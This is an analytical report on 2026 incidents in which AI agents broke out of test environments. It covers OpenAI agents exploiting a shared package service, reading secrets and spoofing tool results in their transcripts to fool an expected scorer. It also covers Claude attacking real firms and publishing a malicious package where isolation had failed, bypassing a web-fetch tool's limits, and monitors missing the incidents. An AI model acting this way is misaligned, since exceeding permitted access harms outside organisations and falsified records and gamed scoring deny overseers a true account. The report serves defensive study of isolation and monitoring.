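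The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 on 19 July, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

### Two layers and their exceptions

On 20 July, OpenAI first blocked all outbound traffic from these workloads, and later removed Artifactory from the environment. Its longer-term remedy for high-risk workloads is the two independent layers of network isolation mentioned earlier. These workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except through a cached web service that some need.

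Other controls aim to stop a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network boundary. This was a danger in July, when agents created new public entry points in OpenAI's cloud account. OpenAI also plans to isolate, restrict or replace the supporting services that workloads can still reach.

A second layer would have been a separate obstacle if it had controlled Artifactory's own connections. If both layers had made an exception for Artifactory, the same flaw would have defeated both, a common-cause failure of the kind discussed earlier. The plan to restrict supporting services is therefore at least as important as the number of layers. The cached web service needs the same scrutiny because it is now the permitted route.

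### False records of what agents did

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI did not pay for the work but gave them free use of its models. It could redact non-public information.

Many of the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks without solving them. They wanted to falsify their transcripts because they believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers without falsifying their transcripts.

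At least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, contained false tool results. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators saw were small, obvious tests like this one. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a summary with the same title that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

These findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found the false results in transcripts that OpenAI itself had supplied. Both accounts could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one METR received, or if nobody altered the log but software under the agent's control sent false results to the harness, which recorded them unchanged. Neither report establishes which explanation, if either, is correct.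 METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope.

If the second explanation is right, protecting the log against later changes would not have helped, because the record was false from the start. A false tool result can hide which command ran, but if that command sends data out, a proxy outside the virtual machine still receives the request.

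In this incident, however, the nearest thing to such a proxy was Artifactory. Agents had administrator rights over it from 26 June until early July and again from 13 July, so an investigator could not safely treat its records from those periods as independent of the agents. This supports the earlier advice to separate the log from the proxy.

METR saw no agent succeed in changing its transcript afterward, but could not rule it out. The transcripts held just over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' containers were reset. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, and agents took over more of OpenAI's infrastructure after that. The count of 96 is probably too low, since the automated search missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways.

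The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious code change with a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in the model's analysis but were not confident they would have caught them.

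### A sealed environment that was open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for agents that had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems.

All three incidents took place in tests built by Irregular, an outside company. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error that neither company knew about had left the machines connected. In one incident, which covered four runs, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, it published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. The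 package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the last incident, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realized that the company was real.

Anthropic's agents found an open path to the outside and did not have to get past the controls on an exit, as OpenAI's did. A working default-deny rule would have been enough to stop them, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Testers could have found the error by trying to reach an outside site before the first run, as Davidovich and colleagues did with their proxy.

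Claude had been falsely told that everything it encountered was simulated, which made matters worse. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, took real websites' certificates as evidence of a simulation because it did not recognize the authorities that had issued them. A decrypting proxy might reinforce this mistake, since its certificates could look just as unfamiliar.

A message from the exit can also correct the model's mistake. For its September assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding one line to a tool's output that looked like a proxy message and said the host was live on the public internet. With that line added, the model never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. Weaker hints that the site was real had no clear effect on its behavior.

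The timing of reminders also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last message before a harmful step restated which systems were in scope, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the step. A checkpoint that restates the limits whenever an agent asks for a new destination may therefore prevent more harmful steps than a single rule at the start of the task.

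The assessment also tested monitors on the incidents. A monitor that read transcripts afterwards, including the model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The model's reasoning can't affect a firewall that checks only whether an address is outside the test network.

### Searching for missed cases

Anthropic's first search also missed an incident. It covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and an AI agent had helped find those runs. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across another batch from runs with internet access. It contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

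The main problem was therefore which transcripts the search covered. If every run had passed through one exit, the exit's log could have supplied the list of transcripts, and nobody would have had to guess which environments were open. But an environment that is open by mistake is the most likely to lack the exit, and its runs would then be missing from the log.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. At five minutes per transcript, human review would have taken about 770,000 hours.

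The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, a search that finds only 47% of them would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

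The first stage also relied on the transcripts, which may show no sign that a script contacted an outside site. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in these incidents, so deliberate hiding is a smaller concern here than in the OpenAI case.

### Limits inside a tool

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes milder cases. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and notified each agency.

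These cases show two weaknesses of narrower controls. First, a limit built into one tool fails when the tool does not recognize a request that the limit should cover, as happened here. Second, as noted earlier, permission to reach a site usually includes permission to use whatever the site offers, in this case a form. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, describes the submission as an invented tip to the police.

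Anthropic responded by ending live web access in its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reported. This rule is much simpler to enforce than a limit inside a tool, but it makes the tests less like real work. Some of Anthropic's examples came from internal use, where agents may still need the web, rather than from evaluations.

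The main cases of the year differ in how much access the testers meant to give. The UK AISI case in the table comes from a test the institute reported on 4 August. Anthropic notes that the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access.

| Case | Intended access | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Software packages, through a shared service | Agents exploited flaws in the service |
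| Anthropic's agents in Irregular's tests | None | A configuration error left the internet open |
| UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Live internet | The agent took unauthorized actions |
| Anthropic's October cases | Web access, with limits on the fetch tool | Agents got around limits and misused real sites |

The OpenAI case is the only one in which agents broke out through a shared service that stood between them and the internet. The Irregular cases support sealing the boundary and testing it, but they provide little evidence of how well a proxy withstands attack.

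### Few cases, reported mainly by the companies

The most serious cases came from cybersecurity tests in which developers had reduced the models' safeguards and asked them to break into something. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions that customers get. The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often ordinary agents would attack an exit, but they show that a capable agent can find unknown flaws in one, which a human intruder could also have exploited.

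The numbers also don't establish a failure rate. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but those runs had no working exit that could fail. Nobody has counted the tests in which an agent attacked a proxy and failed to get past it.

The companies' explanations have also changed. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased and its actions reckless. When separate copies of Mythos 5 judged the tool results from the incident one at a time, they concluded that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions.

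In its first statement, OpenAI said the agents were after the test solutions, but METR's investigators later found that most of the agents seemed more interested in how the scorer worked. This affects what an operator should protect, because hiding the solutions would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or what repairs it planned, so the published explanation of why the exit failed comes largely from the company that ran it. Anthropic has signed a broader agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks. It gives the investigators access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with them.
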